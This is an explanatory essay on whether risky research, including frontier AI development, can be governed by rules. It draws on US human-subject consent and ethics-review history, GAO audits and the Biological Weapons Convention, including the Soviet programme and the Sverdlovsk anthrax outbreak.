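# Can Dangerous Technological Research Be Governed by Rules? Human-Subject Consent Rules and Other Precedents for AI

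## The argument, the objection to it, and the kinds of rule

Research governance consists of the laws, funding terms and professional agreements that set conditions on scientists' work. Most research needs no special permission, but a doctor who wants to test a new drug on patients generally needs their informed consent, meaning their voluntary agreement after hearing the study's purpose, its risks and the alternatives. A biologist who wants to study human embryos in Britain needs a licence from a state regulator. Since 1975 a treaty has forbidden its member states to develop biological weapons. Consent rules protect the people in an experiment, while other limits guard against accidents or the misuse of results by outsiders years later.

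Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to treat these limits as precedents. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, looked for lessons in bans on products such as weapons and drugs and on activities such as slavery. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* (2025), a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that governments already ban dangerous technology such as chemical weapons. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research on AI algorithms and chips. Its drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information on certain atomic topics is secret from the moment anyone produces it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the same act but cautions that any scheme for classifying AI research must also fit constitutional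 law. The systems at issue are mainly frontier AI models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning from precedent is short:

1. Societies restrict some risky research. (Fact.)
2. People sometimes break those restrictions. (Fact.)
3. Many of the restrictions are worth having all the same. (A judgment of value, which leans on a factual estimate of how much harm they prevent.)
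4. So the prospect that some people would break rules on AI does not by itself show that such rules would be worthless. (An inference from the other three.)

Hardly anyone disputes the two facts. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists about ten valuable kinds of technology and research, including nuclear energy, gene drives and human cloning, that she guesses have slowed drastically because of concern over safety or ethics. A Hoover Institution paper of October 2025 reports that Russia, North Korea and Syria have recently used banned chemical weapons against dissidents and faced few lasting consequences.

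Whether the restrictions are worth having is harder to settle. In its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) concedes that strategies for managing biological risk "inevitably entail judgements about values". Two people could agree on how many accidents a rule prevents and how many cures it delays, and still disagree about whether to keep it.

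The conclusion removes only one bad reason for having no rules. Someone who accepts it can still oppose every proposed AI bill because they think the costs are too high. Grace is arguing against treating a regulation as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project. She calls this a bad mental habit and thinks it is common among people who worry about AI, though she allows that the diagnosis may be unfair.

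A few violations do defeat a rule in one case, when each violation is very likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each forbidden project has the same independent chance *p* of causing one. If *n* projects go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take a rule that cuts the number of projects from ten to two. If *p* is 5%, the overall risk falls from about 40% to about 10%, and few people would call that rule pointless. If *p* is 90%, the risk falls only from nearly 100% to 99%. These figures are invented, but people do disagree about how large *p* is. Anyone who thinks that a single reckless AI project would probably cause a catastrophe needs a rule with almost no violations, or must value the rule for delaying the catastrophe.

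### Two kinds of objection

The defeatist objection is the claim that rules on dangerous technology are pointless because someone will develop it anyway. It takes three forms, which rest on different facts:

- Inevitability: nobody can stop the research, so a ban only drives it into secrecy, as a biotechnology entrepreneur insists in a passage that Smith (2026), in *Do We Have the Will or Desire to Prevent Biotechnological Anarchy*, quotes in order to dispute it.
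- Competition: developers who obey a rule lose ground to those who ignore it, a point that Kaushal and Nolan (2015) make about advanced AI, according to the summary in *Regulation and AI risk*.
- Speed: science changes faster than lawmakers can write rules for it, a difficulty that WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists among the main ones in the life sciences.

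A person can believe that rules will probably fail without opposing them. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column that the Irish Times carried in June 2026, argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI, but that the attempt will in all probability fail because companies are racing one another and so are the United States and China.

A separate objection leaves the history alone and denies that it carries over. On this view, rules on pathogens or on human experiments may well have done good, but AI lacks the features that made them enforceable. Work on a dangerous virus needs the virus. Work on a dangerous AI model needs computers that companies also use for ordinary business, it may look much like work on a harmless model until late in the day, and it promises far more money. (Some people try to close the distance from the other side, by describing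 AI development as an experiment on everyone.)

Answering the two objections requires different evidence. A single rule that clearly reduced dangerous research is enough to refute the claim that such rules are always pointless. Cases from biology, however many, cannot answer the claim that AI is different unless we also know why a given rule held and whether the same cause is present in AI.

### Rules on research, on products and on use

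Much of the research in dispute is dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. WHO uses the term for work that scientists do for peaceful purposes but that someone else could deliberately misuse, and says the principles also apply to sciences other than biology. It reserves "dual-use research of concern" for work that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. Neither definition covers accidents, in which nobody misuses anything. One example is the death of Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox. According to the Hoover Institution paper, she was a medical photographer whose darkroom was one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus.

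A government can step in at several points between an idea and the harm it could lead to. A rule on research limits what people may investigate or make. A rule on products sets conditions for selling or releasing the result. A rule on use forbids a harmful act, whoever made the tool. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, and the convention that opened for signature in 1972 extended the prohibition to their development, production and stockpiling.

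Existing AI law applies mostly at the product stage. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, exempts research and development on AI systems until a developer puts a system on the market or into service. An argument for this choice appears in Communications of the ACM's *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, which describes regulation as a "blunt and slow-moving instrument" that can stifle a fast-moving field, and offers guidelines for AI applications.

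Some of the risk may arrive before there is any product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the AI laws of 2025 back to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins and that danger comes from outside users. But an AI company can use its strongest model internally to write code and run experiments while customers and regulators know little about it. Drug companies, by contrast, must send trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing. A precedent from research governance therefore supports rules on what AI companies do before release, which most AI law does not yet attempt. Consent rules are not an argument for product rules such as labelling requirements for chatbots.

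### Five instruments

An outright ban forbids the conduct whoever does it and whatever the reason. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the 189 members of the *Biological Weapons Convention* undertake never under any circumstances to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. The treaty also gives them a right to exchange biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, so even under an outright ban, someone must judge whether a laboratory's purpose is peaceful.

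Prior review lets research go ahead once an outside body has looked at the plan. The standard example is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people before it starts; many countries call it a research ethics committee. It judges one project at a time and can send a plan back for changes.

A licence is a state's permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates embryo research in Britain, sets out its procedure in *Applying for a research licence*. Applicants first obtain approval from an independent ethics committee and name a person responsible for compliance. Reviewers then check that the project needs human embryos, and that it needs the number requested. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and a committee decides whether to grant the licence, which lasts at most three years.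 Criminal law backs the licensing system, and growing an embryo for longer than 14 days can bring up to ten years in prison, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025).

A funding condition binds researchers because they would lose public money by breaking it. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an institution that breaks the rules on making pathogens more dangerous can lose its current federal grants and its eligibility for new life-sciences money for up to five years. That is a heavy penalty for a university, but it may be no penalty at all for a company with private investors. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take a new statute. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to follow the rules, and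 warns that refusing may count against them if they apply for it later.

A voluntary pause is a moratorium that researchers impose on themselves. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. The pause had no legal force. It depended on scientists caring what other scientists thought of them, and on the field being small enough for that to matter.

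### When a rule works

A rule works if it reduces the conduct it forbids and its drawbacks are acceptable. Its effect is the number of forbidden projects there would have been without it, minus the number there are with it. Critics usually point instead to the enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule forbids and what anyone detects, stops or punishes. Evidence of violations shows that some forbidden projects still happen, but not how many the rule prevented. If there are fifty violations, there might have been five hundred without the rule, or the same fifty.

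Restricting research can have large downsides. Grace, who favours taking restraint seriously, reports that the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. How many of those deaths can be attributed to the ban depends on whether a vaccine would have worked, which the trials would have tested. On a smaller scale, she estimates that privacy and ethics-review requirements added perhaps more than half the effort of a harmless survey she ran. WHO says a robust system should keep undue burdens and costs low, but deciding what is undue is again a value judgment.

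N₀ is hard to estimate because it describes a world that never happened. Britain's limit on embryo research shows that even perfect compliance can be poor evidence of a rule's effect. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the published literature and found no study that had grown a human embryo past 14 days, even in places where the law may permit it. But when Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, growing an embryo for that long was a "purely imaginary" notion, as the law firm Bristows puts it in *Human embryo research*, and it has been feasible only since 2016. The rule therefore probably prevented very little for roughly its first 25 years, because scientists could not have broken it. The limit has now begun to constrain research, and the HFEA has recommended that the government extend it. It is still unclear why nobody has published such a study from the more permissive countries.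 Scientists there may respect a norm that has spread well beyond Britain, or they may find the technique too hard.

Other causes also make a rule's effect harder to judge. A government may forgo a weapon because it is not much use, a possibility Grace raises about the entry for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on her own list. N₁ is also uncertain wherever violators can hide, so treaties often include verification procedures, by which the parties check that the others are keeping the rule. Researchers can still make rough estimates by comparing conduct before and after a rule, or by comparing those it covers with those just outside its reach, such as laboratories with and without federal grants. These comparisons are weakened because the people most eager to do the forbidden work have the most reason to move out of the rule's reach.

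### The seven cases

Seven attempts to govern research supply the evidence:

- consent and ethics review for research on people
- the treaty ban on biological weapons
- the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research
- limits on gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties and in its disputed form makes pathogens more dangerous
- rules against creating gene-edited babies
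- US export controls on encryption
- the recent rules for developing frontier AI models

Together, the precedents cover all five instruments, and some went badly. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme after joining the biological weapons treaty, and the US government dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000.

The set includes failures because successes alone cannot show what made them succeed. For example, if rules that held and rules that collapsed both carried heavy penalties, penalties alone cannot explain the difference. Every entry on Grace's list is something that did slow down, so the list shows that restraint has happened but not how often attempts at it fail. Encryption also matters because it is the one older case in which the government tried to control software and mathematics, so it most resembles AI.

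## Consent and ethics review for research on people

The US government built its rules on experiments with people piece by piece between 1962 and 1991, largely after disclosures of dangerous or controversial studies, according to *Scientific Research* (1996), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The principle that subjects must agree to an experiment is older, but it did not by itself stop the most notorious American case.

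### From the Nuremberg Code to the Common Rule

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted a group of German doctors and officials, most of them over experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. The judgment set out ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code, and the first is the subject's voluntary consent. The code made whoever ran an experiment responsible for ensuring that the consent was genuine. It set up no committee to review plans in advance and no penalty for ignoring the conditions. Many American doctors saw the code as a verdict on Nazi crimes that had little bearing on their own work.

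The US government prosecuted the case that produced the Nuremberg Code in 1947. Its Public Health Service was then 15 years into a study of untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

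Other researchers were openly ignoring consent. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 studies that he considered unethical, most of them taken from published papers. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the cells were. Beecher trusted conscientious investigators more than regulations, but that year the Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it funded at outside institutions. Review did not protect the men in the Service's own syphilis study, because the advisers who considered it in 1969, nearly all doctors, shared the researchers' outlook and recommended continuing it.

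Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, two years after a newspaper story exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. The act required any institution that wanted federal health money for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB). It also created a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles and tied each to a practice. Respect for persons requires informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and do good, requires weighing risks against benefits. Justice requires researchers to select subjects fairly, and not because they are poor, confined or easy to manipulate.

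In 1991, 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of the health department's regulations, which became known as the Common Rule. The government published a major revision in 2017. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) gives January 2018 as the revision's starting date, but most of it took effect a year later. The revision exempted more low-risk research and ended yearly re-review for many minimal-risk studies.

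The main change since Nuremberg is that a researcher can no longer be the only judge of whether the risks are acceptable and the consent is adequate. Unless the research is exempt, an institutional review board must approve the plan before the work begins, and the institution can lose money if it allows work without approval. The board has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, though one experienced member can review certain low-risk studies alone.

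### One study, from assurance to penalty

The New York State Psychiatric Institute ran a trial of levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, in older adults with depression and slowed movement. The trial went badly wrong, so it went through stages of the oversight system that most studies never reach.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, supported the trial. Before an institution can use such money for research on people, it must give the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a written promise to follow the federal rules, called an assurance. The assurance also names the IRB that will review the institution's studies. The institute's is Federalwide Assurance 6105, according to the *Determination Letter* (2023) from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees assurances. One assurance covers many studies,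 so a fault in one study can put the rest at risk.

The researcher then submits a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, to the IRB. For a drug trial, a majority of members must meet, including at least one nonscientist, and members with a conflict of interest may not take part. The board judges whether the study keeps risks as low as possible, whether the expected benefits justify those risks and whether subjects are chosen fairly. Under the regulations, it is supposed to leave aside the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The board can approve the protocol, demand changes or reject it.

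IRB members told GAO in the 1990s that they spent most of their time on the consent document. Its basic elements are:

- a statement that this is research, with its purpose, duration and procedures
- the foreseeable risks, and any expected benefits
- the alternatives, such as an established treatment
- how far the researchers will keep records confidential
- what compensation or treatment is available for injuries, if the study carries more than minimal risk
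- whom to contact with questions or to report an injury
- a statement that taking part is voluntary and that the person can leave at any time without penalty

Ethics boards can waive some consent requirements for certain low-risk studies. Boards read the consent form but rarely watch a researcher explain it to a patient, so they don't know what the patient understood.

An IRB must review a riskier study again at least once a year while it is running. Officials and experts told GAO in 1996 that these continuing reviews were typically superficial or did not happen, partly because boards relied on researchers' own reports. In one case, an IRB had approved implanting an experimental device in 75 people. The surgeon told the board he had implanted it in 37, but federal reviewers found that he and his colleagues had implanted it in 258.

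The psychiatric institute's trial had a similar weakness. Its protocol set criteria for who could safely take part. The lead researcher, Bret Rutherford, falsely reported that participants met them, according to The Transmitter's *Former Columbia University psychiatrist committed research misconduct, says federal watchdog*. A review board can do little to enforce sound criteria if its only information comes from the researcher who is breaking them.

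Institutions must also report unexpected problems and serious breaches to OHRP. In 2021 the office received a report that a participant in the levodopa trial had died by suicide, according to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. OHRP normally starts by asking the institution to investigate itself and report its findings, according to the HHS web page for the office. In this case OHRP staff found problems well beyond the levodopa trial, including failures in how the institute's IRB reviewed proposals. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran the compliance division, said the investigation took perhaps 60% to 70% of the division's time.

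In June 2023 OHRP stopped all HHS-funded clinical research at the institute, and NIH suspended its grants for research on people. The institute had already paused its own studies, 417 in all according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital*. In March 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to both the IRB and Rutherford, according to The Transmitter's *FDA describes objectionable conditions at New York State Psychiatric Institute*. Rutherford's papers were retracted, and he agreed to a three-year ban on federal funding, followed by a period of supervised research, according to a compliance page at the University of Virginia. OHRP closed the case with its *Determination Letter* (2025) in April 2025, about four years after the death was reported.

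### Where the rules get their force

No general federal law requires everyone who experiments on people to get a board's approval. The rules apply to researchers through two things that most of them need.

The US government enforces consent and ethics review rules through its control of federal research money and of permission to sell drugs and medical devices. Permission to sell matters to companies that never apply for a grant. The FDA applies its own consent and IRB rules to trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Before the FDA approves a new drug, the manufacturer must show that the trials complied. A company that skipped consent would risk losing the use of data it needs to sell the drug.

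Research institutions and medical journals can extend the federal rules beyond their legal scope. In 1995, almost every large research institution with a multi-study assurance had promised to apply the rules to all its research on people, including work without federal money. Medical journals generally expect ethics approval, so an academic who avoids review may struggle to publish. A few states, including Maryland, also have laws that cover privately funded research.

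The rules don't cover private research that involves no FDA-regulated product, at an organisation that has not volunteered to follow them. GAO gives the example of a new surgical technique tested with private money. An internet company's experiments on its own users can also fall outside the rules, as Facebook's did. In ordinary medicine, the line between research and treatment can be unclear, and a doctor who tries an unproven procedure on a patient may regard it as treatment and never think of asking an IRB to review it.

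### What GAO found in 1996 and 2009

GAO's 1996 report is the closest thing to an official assessment of whether the system works. GAO concluded that oversight "appears to have reduced the likelihood" of serious abuses comparable to past ones. It credited IRBs and federal agencies with making researchers more aware of ethical standards and with deterring abuse.

The evidence for this was thin. GAO's auditors read files and interviewed officials, researchers and outside experts, many of whom worked within the system, but they had no comparable group of researchers outside it. GAO acknowledged that little data directly measured the effect of the regulations. Medical culture was also changing in those years, so some of the improvement might have happened without the rules.

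According to the report, some boards reviewed so many studies that they spent a minute or two on each, and FDA inspectors found one that had reviewed as many as 200 proposals and ongoing studies at a single meeting. Inspectors also found researchers sitting on the boards that reviewed their own work. In letters to individual researchers between 1980 and 1995, the FDA described forged signatures on consent forms, invented data and a failure to report a subject's death.

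The FDA issued the results of about 158 inspections of drug-research IRBs a year, and in just under three years it sent 31 warning letters about serious deficiencies. That is roughly one letter for every 15 inspections, if all the letters came from those inspections. Lesser faults were far more common. Over about two years the agency asked some 200 boards to make voluntary corrections, more than half the number it would have inspected in that time. So most boards seem to have followed the main requirements while getting some details wrong. The sample was not random, because the FDA gave priority to boards with a bad record and to ones it had not known about before.

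GAO later tested the system undercover and reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009). Its investigators invented an IRB that had only a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real medical company asked this board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The trial had private funding and used no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have let it begin without registering with any federal agency.

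The investigators also invented a medical device company. They applied to HHS for an assurance on its behalf and named their own fake board as the reviewer. HHS approved the application without speaking to anyone. The law required the department to consider whether the board was adequate, but OHRP's director said he would need more staff to do that.

Finally, they sent three real IRBs a plan to test a fictitious surgical device on women. One board judged it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously, without checking the false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. An employee of the second board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the riskiest thing he or she had seen there. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast admitted that its system had vulnerabilities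 and later closed.

The operation proved that a determined fraudster could get through review. It is a poor guide to how often that happens, because GAO tested only three boards and chose ones with lighter paperwork. The two refusals are also some evidence that review can work. Neither board knew that it was being watched, and both asked questions too detailed for the investigators to answer.

### How often inspectors visit

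By 2021 the United States had 2,303 active institutional review boards, run by about 1,800 organisations. In its 2023 report, GAO counted an average of 133 FDA inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. Officials at the Office for Human Research Protections said they aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that combined rate, a board would be inspected about once every 17 years on average.

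That figure assumes that each inspection covers a different board, that the two agencies never visit the same one and that every board is equally likely to get a visit. It also treats every board as open to inspection by both agencies, when some answer to only one. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Boards counted | Inspections a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,303 | 133 by the FDA, 3.5 by OHRP | about 17 years |
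| All 2,303, at the FDA's pace before the pandemic | 153 by the FDA, 3.5 by OHRP | about 15 years |
| The 1,481 under the FDA | 133 | about 11 years |
| The 2,149 under OHRP | 7, including those prompted by complaints | about 290 years |

Visits are less evenly spread than these averages suggest. The FDA's 1,599 inspections over the 12 years covered only 1,054 boards, because it visited some repeatedly. At least 427 of the boards under its authority in 2021 had therefore not been visited in that time, though some may have been new. OHRP's inspections are more thorough. A team of eight to ten people reads the files of 30 to 50 studies and sits in on board meetings. But OHRP completed no routine inspections in 2020 or 2021.

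In 2024 the FDA calculated that inspecting every ethics review board once in five years would take over 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. It decided to concentrate on independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge fees for their reviews. These boards handled about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but had made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect.

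More inspections would not show whether IRBs protect people, because inspectors check minutes, membership and consent forms, and a board can have all of these in order and still make bad decisions. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect people, partly because no validated measure existed. Some boards survey researchers or participants, and one questionnaire asks whether the consent form prepared people for what happened in the study. A more direct test would be to send boards mock protocols with known flaws, much as the undercover investigators did. According to the web page for GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), HHS gathered experts to discuss such methods in 2023 and 2024, and GAO marked its recommendation as met, although the department had not adopted any of the methods.

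### The cuts of 2025 and the position in late 2026

OHRP had a staff of about 20 before the Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025. Redundancies, resignations and early retirements reduced that to nine or ten. PureSource News, which puts the number at ten, reports that the advice when the office opened in 2000 was to employ at least 42. HHS also ended the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, the outside experts whom OHRP had asked in 2023 how to measure IRBs' effectiveness.

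The cuts also removed people who were trying to make the rules less burdensome. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. She had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study provisions of the revised Common Rule (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*).

HHS says that OHRP remains fully engaged and capable. The office has continued some of its work, and its *April/May Newsletter* (2026) announced a simpler assurance form. But in December 2025 the department told GAO that staff reductions were slowing its efforts to improve its data on IRBs and to determine how many inspections it needs. If one case at a psychiatric hospital could occupy most of the compliance division before the cuts, the office would now struggle to handle two such cases at once.

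The Common Rule was still in force in late 2026. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes plans to exempt more low-risk research and make minor protocol changes easier. A notice about the plans also mentions redefining "undue influence", the improper pressure or inducement that can make consent less than voluntary. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, argues that this would weaken protection for vulnerable people. Her claim is hard to judge without the proposed text, which HHS had not published when she wrote in September. The department's inspector general also asked in June for comments on whether to loosen anti-kickback rules for sponsors' payments to participants, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026).

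### The cost of review

Critics of IRBs say that the boards do more harm than they prevent, and that this harm goes unnoticed because the patients who suffer it never hear of the treatment that came too late for them. Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate the number of deaths in a 2011 article in the Journal of Internal Medicine. If a treatment will save *L* lives a year once doctors adopt it, and ethics review delays the trial by *d* years, the delay leads to about *L* × *d* deaths. For a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, a six-month delay would lead to 5,000 deaths. On this reasoning, delaying one important trial could kill far more people than the trial would enrol.

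ISIS-2, a trial with over 17,000 heart-attack patients, showed in 1988 that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug together cut the share of patients who died from heart and blood-vessel causes within five weeks from about 13% to 8%. Its organisers complained that the long consent forms American hospitals required had slowed recruitment.

Ethics review can also hinder work that hardly resembles an experiment. In Michigan, researchers asked intensive-care units to follow a checklist of simple steps, such as washing hands, when inserting catheters, and infections fell sharply. In 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections objected that the project had not gone through proper ethics review. It dropped the objection in early 2008, after public criticism.

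Whitney and Schneider also explain why boards err on the side of caution. A board can expect an investigation, and perhaps a newspaper story, if someone dies in a study it approved, but nobody investigates it for taking an extra three months to review a study.

The formula needs another factor, the probability *q* that the trial leads to a useful treatment, because most experimental treatments turn out not to work and some are harmful. Including *q* lowers the estimate, but may not lower it enough to justify the boards' reviews. In the example above, if *q* is one in ten, the expected loss is still 500 lives, and few boards could claim to save 500 people by reviewing one trial. The example is extreme, though, because very few trials concern treatments that save 10,000 people a year.

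A better reply concerns *d*. Abolishing ethics review would not bring every result forward by the full length of the review, because trials also wait for funding, contracts and drug supplies, often at the same time. Much of the delay also comes from arrangements that the government can change without giving up consent, such as having a separate board at every hospital in a large trial. Since 2020, the Common Rule has generally required a single board for the federally supported studies it covers.

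The estimate also leaves out the benefits of review. Nobody knows how many deaths and injuries IRBs prevent, including those avoided when researchers drop a dangerous idea before submitting it. Review may also help preserve public trust. If a scandal made people unwilling to join trials, research would slow down, though nobody knows by how much.

Even perfect data would not settle all of the disagreement, because consent rules exist to respect people's choices as well as to save lives. Someone who thinks it is wrong to experiment on people without their knowledge will still think so even if the experiment would have helped others. The critics mostly accept this for risky studies, but they object to long forms and slow committees for studies that carry little risk.

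Researchers and regulators can disagree about what participants should be told. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within accepted medical guidelines. The babies on lower oxygen were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness but more likely to die. The results led paediatricians to change their guidelines, which probably saved lives. In 2013 the US Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent forms had failed to describe the foreseeable risks. It then suspended its enforcement until it could explain to researchers which risks count as foreseeable, and it was still finalising that guidance ten years later.

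### Why researchers follow rules that inspectors rarely check

Review boards examine every riskier study before it starts. The 17-year interval measures only how often someone checks the boards, so it makes the rules sound weaker than they are. Federal inspection is a small part of the oversight. Most of the checking is local, and universities and hospitals pay for most of that.

Institutions follow the rules because they have a lot to lose. Suppose that ignoring the rules would save a research hospital $1 million a year, and that getting caught would cost it $200 million in grants. Complying would then save money on average if the chance of getting caught were above one in 200 a year. These figures are invented, but an inspection every 17 years means about a one in 17 chance of a visit in any given year. The true risk from inspection is lower, because inspectors miss things and rarely impose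 the maximum penalty. But patients, their families and colleagues can also complain to OHRP, and in the 1990s most reports of noncompliance came from the institutions themselves.

Researchers also usually have only a modest temptation to cheat, because a scientist who wants to test a drug can nearly always do so lawfully by filling in the forms, waiting for approval and recruiting people who agree to take part. The rules mostly change how researchers carry out a study and only occasionally prevent it. A rule that banned a whole line of research would give people a much stronger reason to evade it, and achieving the same compliance might take far more inspection.

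Attitudes have also changed. Beecher found most of his examples in medical journals, where the researchers had published them with no apparent embarrassment. The worst offenders in the FDA's later files were forging consent signatures, which is still abuse, but people forge a document only when they expect trouble without it. This evidence is indirect, and the law's effect can't be separated from that of a wider change in medical ethics. Together with GAO's judgment, though, it makes it likely that the rules reduced serious abuse, which is hard to reconcile with the defeatist objection.

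Light inspection of research on people is tolerable partly because a single breach usually harms a limited number of people. It works best on institutions that want to stay in business and keep their grants, and it does little to stop someone who is willing to lie, as the surgeon and the undercover investigators showed.

The cuts at OHRP may show how much federal oversight matters. If hospitals and universities keep up their standards with only nine or ten federal officials overseeing them, then habit and local review were probably the main things maintaining those standards. This will be hard to tell, because an office with fewer investigators will discover fewer violations whether or not researchers are committing more of them.

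## The treaty ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has never had inspectors, and the governments it binds have no funder to cut them off if they cheat. The Soviet Union, which helped to draft the treaty, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member. Yet no government today claims a right to such weapons, so people cite the treaty both as a success for rules on dangerous science and as a warning against trusting such rules.

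### What the treaty forbids

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use those agents in war. The article defines the ban by purpose and does not list banned germs, an approach specialists call the general purpose criterion. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the ban covers everything relevant unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

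Banning biological weapons by purpose suits dual-use science because the same organism can be used in a vaccine or a weapon. A list of banned organisms would stop the vaccine work too, and it would need revising whenever scientists found or made a new organism. A ban by purpose already covers pathogens that nobody has discovered. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* credits this breadth with helping the treaty survive decades of scientific change. It also finds the treaty's definitions harder to apply now that a weapon may consist of data, design tools and a series of experiments instead of a single object.

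Inspectors cannot tell what tanks and freezers are for by counting them. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) points out that the equipment for making a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a secret programme. Earlier control efforts even considered restricting breweries, according to Lewis (2026) in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. Proving a violation usually takes evidence of intent, such as documents or a witness, or the discovery of something with no innocent use, such as a filled bomb.

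Defensive work is especially hard to judge. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. US officials said they were studying a threat, which the treaty allows. Critics replied that Article I makes no exception for building a weapon to study it.

Article I does not forbid research. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, but the ban in the final text begins with development, and the treaty's members have never agreed where research ends and development begins. A laboratory may study a deadly pathogen to make a vaccine. Even civilian research that makes pathogens more dangerous is lawful under the treaty if its purpose is peaceful. The treaty applies to individual scientists only through national law, and the US Congress did not make the forbidden activities a crime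 until 1990.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. After signing the treaty, it hid the work and expanded it. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but did much of its work for the military. Other laboratories belonged to the defence and agriculture ministries. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s. That is one insider's figure, but other accounts also describe tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

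An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city and asked for an explanation in 1980, but Moscow repeated its claim. Some Western scientists found the claim plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the US government to give up biological weapons. The KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

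Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the wider programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. In January 1991 a British-American team visited four of the sites. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, and the team was not convinced but had no proof that it was offensive.

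In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged that the weapons programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to stop. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and he told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths. Alibek emigrated to the United States the same year. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported in Science that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip of the city that was directly downwind of the military laboratory on one particular day.

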